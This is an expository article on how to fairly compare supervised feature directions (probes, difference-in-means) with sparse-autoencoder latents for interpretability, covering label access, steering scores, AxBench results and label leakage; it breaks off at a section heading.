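# Baselines for judging whether one feature discovery method is more interpretable than another

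## Two ways of finding features, and what "more interpretable" can mean

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network has learned by examining its internal computation as well as its outputs. In a language model, they examine *activations*. An activation is the vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or a piece of one). Single entries in this vector are usually hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. They assume that a concept such as positive sentiment corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, and that the projection of an activation onto that direction shows roughly how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,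 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. A *feature direction* is a direction that researchers take to represent one concept.

Two families of methods produce feature directions. Supervised methods learn one direction from labelled examples of a chosen concept. Unsupervised dictionary learning needs only many activations, and it yields thousands of directions at once, which people or other models name afterwards. It is hard to test fairly which family gives more interpretable features, partly because "more interpretable" covers several different claims and partly because only supervised methods start from a known concept.

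### Directions from labelled examples

Sentiment is a convenient running example, since it is simple and well studied. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", some with positive words and some with negative ones, and recorded the activation h at the adjective. The simplest supervised method, *difference-in-means*, subtracts one average from another:

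d = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

If the positive activations average (4, 1) and the negative ones average (1, 1), then d = (3, 0). The second coordinate of d is 0 because both groups have the same average in that coordinate.

A *probe* is a classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation into a probability:

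P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probability is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The feature direction is w scaled to length one. Difference-in-means depends only on the two averages, but a probe's weights also depend on how the examples are spread around those averages, so the two directions can differ.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Tigges and colleagues found that the probe's direction and the difference-in-means direction were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means identical directions. They had GPT-4 judge the sentiment of the words in ordinary web text with the most extreme projections onto each direction. The probe's direction classified 89% of the words correctly, and the difference-in-means direction 80%. Some of that gap may come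 from GPT-4's judgments, which humans checked only cursorily. Even so, two nearly identical vectors scored nine percentage points apart, which is a reason for caution when two different methods differ by less.

### Directions without labels

The main unsupervised method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. It has two parts:

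encoder: z = ReLU(E h + b)

decoder: ĥ = D z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z usually has several times more entries than h, and each entry is a *latent*. A latent has an activation value, its entry in z, and a direction, the matching column of D. All the columns together form the *dictionary*. The rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises

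L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second puts a price on activity, and λ sets the price. Developers normally fix the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could cut the second term by shrinking z and stretching D to match, with no fewer latents active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss with one shared matrix for both parts. The penalty has the side effect of shrinking the values of latents that ought to be active, and some later designs replace it with a hard limit that keeps only the k largest entries of z.

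This loss doesn't refer to any concepts, so the latents have to be named after training. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed another language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. At this rate, a million descriptions cost about $200.

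The choice of excerpts affects the name. Excerpts with only the strongest activations tend to give a specific description that misses contexts where the latent activates weakly, while excerpts from the whole range of strengths can give a description too broad to be informative. Some latents are active so rarely that there is little to describe. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% per layer were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample.

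### Two scores that run in opposite directions

A common measure of how well a direction detects a concept is *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a latent has the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three positive reviews, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on three negative ones. The positive review has the higher value in seven of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ties count as half, which matters because latents are zero on most texts.

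The *auto-interpretability score* measures how well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it. For example, a latent might have the description "praise for a film" and activate on five of ten texts. If the judging model picks out four of those five and wrongly adds one other text, it is right on eight of the ten and the score is 0.8. Paulo and colleagues call this form detection. In an older form, the judging model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 on this older form. The latent that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words that begin with it.

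AUROC measures whether a latent follows a given human label, while the auto-interpretability score measures whether some description matches a given latent's activity. A latent can therefore have a high auto-interpretability score and an AUROC near chance. For example, the description of a latent that is active only on praise for a film's soundtrack could be nearly perfect. But if the latent is active on one positive review in ten and on no negative ones, its AUROC for positive sentiment is 0.55, because the other nine positive reviews tie with the negative ones at zero.

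Cunningham and colleagues base the claim in their title on the auto-interpretability score. They compared 150 directions per method and found higher average scores for their SAEs than for single entries of the activation, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in early layers and shrank with depth. In the fourth layer the SAE was about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer it scored barely higher than the alternatives. None of these methods uses labels, so the result is a reason to prefer SAEs to other unsupervised methods, but it doesn't show how SAEs compare with a probe, which is trained on labels.

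### Four claims under one phrase

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four outcomes that authors often conflate. A method may recover the features the model really has. Its features may have descriptions that predict when they are active or what they do. They may be faithful to the computation, meaning that the model uses them in the way the explanation states. Or they may be useful for a stated task, such as flagging hostile reviews. A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another, and most of these combinations have examples involving sentiment.

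Recovery is the hardest to check, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can check it on synthetic data, where they plant the features themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite one such experiment with 128 planted features. An SAE limited to 20 active latents per input recovered 98.4% of them. The same design with 50 active latents recovered only 23.4%, so recovery can depend heavily on a setting that an experimenter might choose for convenience.

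For real models the evidence is indirect. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote up 221 events in matched positive and negative versions, each in eight styles (formal, casual, child-friendly and so on), and computed a difference-in-means direction across all of them. On new events, this direction closely matched the average positive–negative difference within the tone styles or the audience styles, with cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But for individual pairs of texts, it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the rest is presumably due to the wording of particular sentences, which averaging removes. Some of it was systematic, because in all three models they tried, the researchers could tell the style from what remained after they removed the shared direction, better than with shuffled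 labels.

There is a stable sentiment direction, but it accounts for less than half of what changes when a text goes from negative to positive. Whether it "recovers" the sentiment feature depends on whether the model has one such feature or several related ones. If it has several, an SAE with separate latents for formal praise and casual praise could describe the model more accurately, yet it would still score lower than difference-in-means in any test that allows only one latent for "positive".

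A description that predicts when a feature activates also does not guarantee that the feature can be used to control the model. To steer a model, researchers add a feature direction to its activations as it generates text, to try to push the output towards a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates an input score, which measures whether a latent is active on the words it appears to stand for, from an output score, which measures whether steering with it produces such words. Latents with high input scores were relatively poor at steering even when they looked relevant to the concept, and those with high output scores were much better. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a ranking by that score would place it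 low even though it may be good for steering.

Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of movie-review phrases with opposite sentiment, replaced the component of one phrase's activation along a candidate direction with the other's, and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. In Pythia-1.4B, the logistic probe's direction flipped 16.8% of predictions. A direction from distributed alignment search, a supervised method that directly optimises the effect on the output, flipped 53.5%. The probe's direction classified words more accurately, 89% against 86%, but that result comes from a different model, GPT-2 small. The flip test also favours distributed alignment search, which was trained on this kind of effect. Still, 16.8% is low for the direction that best classified words by sentiment.

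A high flip rate would not settle the matter either. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small counterexample, adapted from an argument by Makelov and colleagues and illustrated here with sentiment. A model has activations with three coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and the third. A positive text gives (2, 0, 1) and a negative text gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate tracks sentiment but does not affect the output. The difference in output comes entirely from the third coordinate, because the second is always zero on these texts.

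Moving the positive text's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into the negative text changes the negative text's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as for the positive text. The third coordinate doesn't change. The intervention takes information from a coordinate that the model doesn't use and writes it into one that is normally inactive. The direction (1, 1, 0) therefore isn't the model's sentiment mechanism, although it tracks sentiment and changes the output. It may still be good enough for someone who only wants to control the output.

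Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale, with six levels that run from "the feature is encoded in the activations" to "the account predicts what happens under new interventions". They place a successful probe near the bottom. Under either scheme, "method A is more interpretable than method B" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies which claim they mean, and evidence for one claim does not carry over to another.

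### Why the two families do not meet on equal terms

A supervised method starts with a named concept and produces a direction for it that can be tested directly. An SAE produces thousands of unnamed latents, so before researchers can test the SAE on sentiment, they have to find the latent or latents that represent it. This search is a separate method with its own data and errors.

A poor method of searching for latents can make a good dictionary look bad. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of ranking latents by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour and steering with the top few was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. A search over 131,000 candidates can also make a bad dictionary look good, since some latent will fit the labels by chance. The chosen latent may represent more than the intended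 concept. In one example from *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), positive sentiment and scientific topics always occurred together in the SAE's training data, and steering a very small model with the latent for positive sentiment produced a sentence about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system. This is a single example from a barely coherent model, but it illustrates what a wrong match would look like.

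Even a comparison that seems to isolate the effect of the dictionary may be affected by other differences. On CLaS-Bench, a test of steering a model into a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations but only 42.3 on SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two results come from different layers, 20 and 25, because SAEs were available only for some layers. We therefore can't tell how much of the 42-point gap is due to the SAE.

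The tests also have a bias against the SAE, because every test on a named concept leaves out the main reason to train one, which is finding features that nobody thought to label. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods for concepts known in advance and SAEs for exploration. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and see a stronger case for an SAE when one dictionary can be used for many questions.

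The two families also overlap. Tigges and colleagues found one of their sentiment directions with a clustering algorithm that used no labels, but its input consisted of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, so choosing the words had already involved labelling them.

A head-to-head test on a concept such as sentiment therefore involves a series of choices, each of which can favour one side:

1. The experimenter decides which labels each method may use, in training and in the search for a matching latent. This choice bears on results such as those of AxBench, a benchmark on which probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts.
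2. The experimenter picks the test texts, whose topic or wording may give the answer away.
3. A probe has some capacity of its own to fit labels, which researchers measure with control tasks, where the labels are random.
4. A classifier has to turn each representation into a prediction, and it may be stronger on one side than on the other.
5. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. Frozen dictionaries, which keep directions or activation patterns at random values, show how high luck alone can score.
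6. The benchmark's tasks and its scoring rule reward some of the four claims and ignore others.
7. Someone has to check that the winning score follows sentiment itself, and that other ways of measuring sentiment agree with it.

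## Which labels each method is given

SAEs train without labels, but researchers often use labels at several steps when they compare an SAE latent with a probe. They can use labels to train a direction, choose a latent, name it, set a threshold or steering strength, or choose which concepts to test. A method's *label access* is all the labelled information it receives across these steps. When two methods differ in label access, a gap between their scores may be due to the labels.

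### Where labels enter

Supervised methods use labels mainly in training. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of detecting concepts in the activations of Gemma 2 models. Difference-in-means, which uses labels showing which texts contain the concept, reached a mean AUROC of 0.942. Linear artificial tomography used the same texts but ignored those labels, looking instead for the main axis of variation among randomly paired activations. It reached 0.712.

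With an SAE, labels usually enter when someone looks for the latent that matches a concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two rules for this. The first gives latent i the score

sᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over A − mean of zᵢ over B| / (variance of zᵢ over A + variance of zᵢ over B)

where A is a set of texts with the concept and B a set without it. Suppose one latent averages 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, with a variance of 0.1 on each, and another averages 2 on A and 1 on B, with a variance of 1 on each. Their scores are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 1/2 = 0.5, so the rule picks the first latent. A rule that looked only at the difference in means would pick the second.

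The other rule takes the difference in mean value for every latent at once, keeps the largest and smallest entries, sets the rest to zero and passes the result through the decoder to get a steering direction. This is nearly a supervised method. If the researcher kept all the entries, the decoder's constant c would cancel out and the direction would be

D (mean z over A − mean z over B) = (mean ĥ over A) − (mean ĥ over B)

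which is difference-in-means on the rebuilt activations. The SAE acts as a filter on a direction that comes from labels.

Even with identical labels, the selection rule can change the result a lot. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* used the same labelled texts to compare four rules for picking a set of latents to steer Llama-2-7B towards a target sentiment. The steering success rate ranged from 45.1% to 65.6%.

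The descriptions given to latents also affect how interpretable an SAE appears. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of descriptions for the latents of one Gemma SAE. A language model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers measured how well the latent separated these from ordinary text. Their score, clarity, is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts automatic names for latents, averaged 0.43, while the researchers' own automatic descriptions averaged 0.57. AUROC therefore rose from roughly 0.715 to 0.785 with no change to the SAE.

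The choice of threshold affects any score that counts right and wrong answers. Take the latent from the earlier AUROC example, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three positive reviews and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on three negative ones. If any activity counts as "positive", it classifies three of the six reviews correctly. With a threshold of 0.35 it gets five right, but finding that threshold requires labelled reviews. A logistic probe learns its threshold in training, through the offset b. A comparison by accuracy therefore favours the probe unless the latent's threshold is chosen using the same labels. AUROC, which is 7/9 here, doesn't depend on a threshold.

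Steering has a similar setting, the strength with which researchers add a direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives the example of a latent for hair and the prompt "She saw a". At low strength the latent had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated the word "hair". At a strength in between, the model produced a coherent phrase about a girl with messy hair. Someone has to score outputs for the concept to find that middle value, and those scores are also labels.

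The last entry point is the list of concepts, which is easy to overlook because it applies to every method. Some concepts in AxBench are as vague as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which makes it hard to steer a model towards them or to judge whether the steering worked. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used short topic tags such as "baseball" instead. Its SAE scores were well above those in AxBench, but so were its scores for prompting the model to mention the concept, which involves no latent.

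### How AxBench distributes its labels

Wu and colleagues tested the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's names for the latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for these models, so each concept came with a latent. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of the names.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each response. The Gemma model's normal answers to other instructions served as 72 negative examples. These 144 texts were the training set. The test set had about 72 more, including harder negatives that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

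The benchmark includes two SAE entries. One uses the latent that came with the name. For the other, which Wu and colleagues call SAE-A, they computed every latent's highest activation on each training text and chose the latent with the best AUROC on the 144 labels. The three methods that matter most here had the following label access:

| Where labels enter | Difference-in-means | SAE latent with its existing name | SAE latent chosen by labels |
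|---|---|---|---|
| Training the direction | 144 labelled texts | none | none |
| Choosing a latent | not needed | none | 144 labelled texts |
| Linking the name to the direction | through the labelled texts | through an automatic description | through the labelled texts |
| Steering strength | judge's scores on five instructions | judge's scores on five instructions | judge's scores on five instructions |
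| Concept list | names of SAE latents | names of SAE latents | names of SAE latents |

The mean AUROC was 0.942 for difference-in-means, 0.695 for latents with their existing names, and 0.917 for latents chosen by labels. The gap between the first two is 0.247, and choosing latents by labels recovers 0.222 of it, or 90%. Across the four layers, the share recovered ranges from 82% to 95%.

Most of the supervised advantage in detection therefore came from access to labels. The dictionaries nearly always contained a latent that separated the test texts about as well as a purpose-built direction, but the existing names did not identify it. The selection used only training texts, so the 0.917 isn't inflated by choosing on the test set. It may still be flattering, because a classifier that only counts words and never sees an activation scored 0.914 on the same test.

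Two smaller asymmetries remain. Wu and colleagues tuned the trained methods, such as the probe, on ten concepts that overlap with the 500. This can't explain much, because ten concepts are 2% of the list and difference-in-means has no training settings to tune. The concept list probably helps the SAE more, because every concept on it began as a description of a latent. The dictionary is therefore more likely to contain a match than it would be for concepts from an outside source.

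The unequal comparison is useful to someone who wants to detect a known concept today. They can look up a named SAE latent, which scores 0.695, or get labels from a language model and train a direction, which scores 0.942. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training examples at about $0.008 per concept. The two scores are a fair description of that choice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find worse features.

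### Why the same labels did not help steering

For steering, Wu and colleagues had the model answer ten instructions for each concept, at 14 strengths. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who also used this scoring, give an example with a latent for alcohol. The model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave the output 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

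In AxBench's steering test, which is scored out of 2, latents with their existing names averaged 0.165 and latents chosen using labelled examples averaged 0.157. Choosing latents this way had closed nine tenths of the detection gap, but it did not improve steering and may have made it slightly worse. Difference-in-means scored 0.239, which is better but still poor, and prompting scored 0.894.

The likely explanation is that the labels described the model's input, while steering depends on how a direction changes its output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined 215 latents with well-supported descriptions of both what they respond to and what they promote. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents. One latent responds to the word "tourism" and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which might still count as tourism. Another responds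 to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". It would get a concept score of zero for steering even if it detected "progress" extremely well.

Supervised methods have the same problem. The linear probe in AxBench had a detection AUROC of 0.940, but its steering score of 0.098 was lower than that of either kind of SAE latent. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained on detection and steering together, scored 0.938 and 0.543. So giving two methods the same 144 texts does not equalise their label access for every task, because one method's training or selection rule may use the labels for what the test measures while the other's does not.

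### A wrong name and a bad feature look alike

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini generates positive examples from the name given to an SAE latent. Difference-in-means learns a direction from these examples and is tested on more texts generated from the same name. If the name is wrong, the supervised direction still matches the concept being tested, but the latent does not, so the error lowers only the SAE's score.

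Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that is labelled "belt". A language model that writes texts from this label will mostly write about belts and trousers, which won't activate the feature, so it will score like a poor feature. Similarly, suppose a latent is active on a random 30% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones, always at the same value. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.55. The latent for praise of soundtracks, from the previous section, had the same AUROC for positive sentiment, even though that latent is precise and has the wrong label, while this one is close to noise.

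Changing only the name or only the latent can show which one caused a low score. If researchers keep the name and choose another latent, as Wu and colleagues did, a higher score shows that the dictionary had a better match for the name, but not what the original latent was. A higher score after changing only the name shows that the old name described the latent poorly. The rise in clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 is evidence of this kind, and so is the difference in average clarity between names written by the small Llama-3.2-1B (0.39) and by GPT-4o (0.61).

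In Puri and colleagues' tests, better names of the usual kind did not improve steering. They measured steering by faithfulness, which is the largest increase in the share of continuations that express the named concept, divided by the largest increase possible. If 10% of continuations express the concept with the latent switched off and 25% do at the best steering strength, faithfulness is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. Average faithfulness was 0.17 with both the Neuronpedia names and the improved ones.

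But both sets of names came from texts that activate the latents. In another comparison, Puri and colleagues took the names from the words that each latent's direction promotes. Faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29, while clarity fell to 0.38, lower than with either other set. A latent may need two names, one for detection and one for steering, but AxBench uses only one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results for SAEs partly to the automatic names, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

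### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If input labels are the wrong guide for steering, researchers can select latents by what they do to the output. This is the proposal of *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov. Their output score needs no labelled texts. They first multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word predictions, and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified, and look at the best-placed of those 20 tokens. If its rank is r and its probability is p, in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

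P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. The latent for hair scored 0.81. A latent that is active on the word "primary" scored almost zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

Arad and colleagues applied this score to AxBench's concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model and dropped every latent below a threshold. Compared with Wu and colleagues' published results, the improvement looks dramatic:

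| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, as published in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Part of the rise did not come from the filter. At layer 20 the score rose by 0.355, and 0.102 of that (29%) appeared in the rerun without the filter. At layer 31 the share was 75%. The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a new sample of instructions. The supervised methods still have the old judge's scores on the old instructions, so we don't know how much they would have gained from the same changes.

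The filter also removes any concept whose latent steers badly, instead of finding a better latent for it. If two concepts score 0.6 and 0.1, dropping the second raises the mean from 0.35 to 0.6, although no latent steers any better. The supervised methods kept all their concepts, including those the SAE had failed on.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter in a way that accounts for the concepts it drops. For 500 AxBench pairs of concept and latent from the smaller Gemma model, they measured the mean steering score at every possible share of pairs kept and took the area under that curve. Their own filter, in which a language model judges each latent from descriptions of its inputs and outputs, beat the output score by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232/1.305 is 0.94). This test covers one layer of a different model, so it doesn't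 refute the results for the larger one, but it makes a general two- or threefold gain hard to believe.

The idea could still give a fair comparison if researchers used the output score to choose a different latent for each concept, and either kept every concept in the average or dropped the same concepts for all methods.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic names with labels that people had written. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where users tag their own questions. For each latent they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then compared these predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score:

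F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the latent is active enough and the tag is present, FP the number where only the latent is active enough, and FN the number where only the tag is present. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. With Jørgensen and Hansen's setting, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a latent that is often active on posts without the tag scores badly.

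They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then used these pairs to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at two layers. On several forums, the scores were close to the score of about 0.6 that AxBench published for LoRA on this model, though prompting was still clearly better. LoRA is a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

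This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well under a simple human label. One check restored the Neuronpedia names of the latents that the pipeline had selected. These latents still steered better than randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia names, so part of the gain came from picking better latents and not from renaming them. The output score contributed only modestly.

The study is much weaker as a comparison between SAEs and supervised methods. Keeping the 50 best pairs in effect selects concepts that suit the SAE, because a tag that no latent matches never enters the average. In AxBench, LoRA was tested on every concept on the list. The concepts were also different from AxBench's and probably easier, since prompting improved as well. A supervised direction trained on the same tagged posts might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train one.

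Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned more than Wu and colleagues. For each pair they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and in each round of cross-validation they chose the strength on 15 instructions and scored it on the other five. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose from 14 strengths using five instructions. They report choosing the strength independently for every method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all and present their own separate tuning for each latent as a departure from it. Since both studies tuned strengths separately, the difference is in the size of the tuning budget.

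Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the pipeline's settings by hand over several rounds to raise the judge's concept rating, which is part of the final score. They did this on one layer and seven of the forums, so the results from the other layer and the remaining four forums are more trustworthy. The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with its SAEs.

Some errors lowered the SAE's score. The model wrote about a hungry horse when steered with a latent tagged "cavalry", and wrote a code comment in Spanish when steered with one tagged "spain". The judge gave both outputs zero for the concept, although each was related to its tag. With slightly different tags, they might have counted as successes.

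### A matched comparison

A fair test would give both families the same labels, the same tuning budget and the same concepts. In practice this means the following:

1. The concepts come from a source that neither method has influenced, and the researchers fix the list before they run anything. Every concept stays in the average. If the dictionary has no good latent for one of them, that counts against the SAE.
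2. For each concept there are three separate sets of labelled texts: one for training and selection, one for tuning and one for the final test. The supervised method fits its direction on the first set, and the SAE's latent is chosen on the same set. For steering, the three sets consist of instructions, with a judge to score the answers.
3. Both sides get the same number of attempts at everything adjustable, such as thresholds, strengths and the number of latents. An alternative for steering is to compare methods at equal impact on the model. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does this by matching how far each method shifts the model's output distribution.
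4. The same judge scores all methods on the same instructions, in the same run.
5. The researchers report the SAE's results both with and without labels. Without labels, the SAE has only its automatic names to go on.
6. Nobody uses the final test set to choose a latent, name, threshold, strength or concept, or to decide which version of the pipeline to publish.

In the fifth step, the SAE result without labels shows how useful a dictionary and its names are to someone who has no examples of the concept, while the result with labels shows whether the dictionary contains a direction as good as one fitted to the concept. Varying the number of labels would also help. Wu and colleagues did this for ReFT-r1, from 6 examples up to 144, and found that performance levelled off once there were enough. Choosing one latent from a finished dictionary might need fewer examples than fitting a direction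 with thousands of coordinates. If so, SAEs would do best when labels are scarce, and a comparison with 144 examples would not show this.

AxBench's detection result for label-selected latents, 0.917 against 0.942, comes from a design close to this one, differing mainly in the concept list. The closest steering experiment is in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, where difference-in-means, a probe and the four rules for selecting latents all used the same labelled texts. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, difference-in-means succeeded 45.0% of the time and the probe 47.6%, against 45.1% to 65.6% for the SAE. The SAE's lead on sentiment was smaller in Gemma 2 2B. On a task testing whether the model follows its memory or a conflicting text, difference-in-means was slightly ahead of all four rules, at 60.3% against 58.5% to 59.8%.

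When both methods had the labels, the SAE therefore matched or beat difference-in-means on sentiment, which is surprising given the steering scores in AxBench. But each SAE direction combined many latents, often a hundred or more, weighted by their average activation on the labelled texts. The result shows that an SAE can improve a supervised steering direction, but it isn't evidence that any single latent represents sentiment.

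## Test data that give the answer away

A test of two methods can be unfair even when both have the same labels, because the labels may correlate with something simpler than the concept. Suppose the positive reviews in a dataset come from a website whose users write long, excited posts, and the negative ones from a site with terser users. A classifier can then separate the classes by length or exclamation marks without detecting sentiment. This is a form of *label leakage*, in which a method gets information about the correct test label from something other than the concept. Length, exclamation marks, word choice and topic are common examples of a *nuisance*, an attribute that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it.

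### Which methods gain from a shortcut

Suppose 90% of the positive reviews contain an exclamation mark, against 10% of the negative ones. A latent that responds only to exclamation marks, always with the same value, then has an AUROC for positive sentiment of 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9. If the same dictionary has a real sentiment latent with an AUROC of 0.85, a researcher who finds it by searching the latents' names for "positive sentiment" reports 0.85, and the exclamation marks don't raise that score. A researcher who instead picks the latent that scores best on labelled reviews gets the one for exclamation marks and reports 0.9. A probe trained on those reviews can use both signals and may score higher still.

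On new reviews where exclamation marks are equally common in both classes, the sentiment latent still scores 0.85, the other latent falls to 0.5, and the probe loses any part of its score that came from punctuation.

The leak therefore raises the scores of probes and of latents selected using labels, but it raises the scores of latents found by name only by chance. Probes can benefit most because they can combine many weak cues, while a single latent can use only a cue that the dictionary represents.

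Trained probes do pick up such cues. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probe scores back to features in earlier layers. For a toxicity probe, two first-layer features carried most of the traced signal, and by that layer a model has done little to combine words into a meaning. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detected the prompt's domain.

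### A word counter on AxBench

In AxBench, a classifier that used only the text detected concepts almost as well as difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues split each text at the spaces, counted the words and fitted a logistic regression to the counts, using the same 144 training texts as for difference-in-means. This bag-of-words classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means. The label-selected latents averaged 0.917, but the classifier beat them on two of the four concept lists.

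A classifier can separate the positive and negative examples without detecting the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier can learn to recognise which model wrote a text. It can also use genre. For a mathematical concept, the positive examples answer mathematical instructions, but only 15% of the ordinary negatives do. A classifier that detected only mathematics would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925 against those negatives.

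Hard negatives, such as a text about a river bank for a concept about banking, partly prevent this. GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, so recognising the author doesn't help there. If a third of the test negatives were hard, a perfect author detector would score (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.83. But a word counter can still succeed on many hard negatives, because a text about a river bank contains "water" and lacks "loan". Hard negatives also appear only in the test set, so they can reveal a shortcut, but the trained methods can't learn from them to avoid it.

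The bag-of-words result doesn't show that difference-in-means only counts words. Two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, and the concept list leans towards single words, where counting words is a legitimate way to detect the concept. Difference-in-means also beat the word counter on all four lists, possibly because a language model has similar activations for related words, while the word counter can use only the words in its training texts.

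A score of about 0.91 on this test requires no access to the model, so scores near that level are weak evidence that a direction represents a concept in the model's activations. We also can't tell how much of the supervised methods' lead over SAE latents with their existing names comes from author and genre.

### Six surface features and fourteen benchmarks

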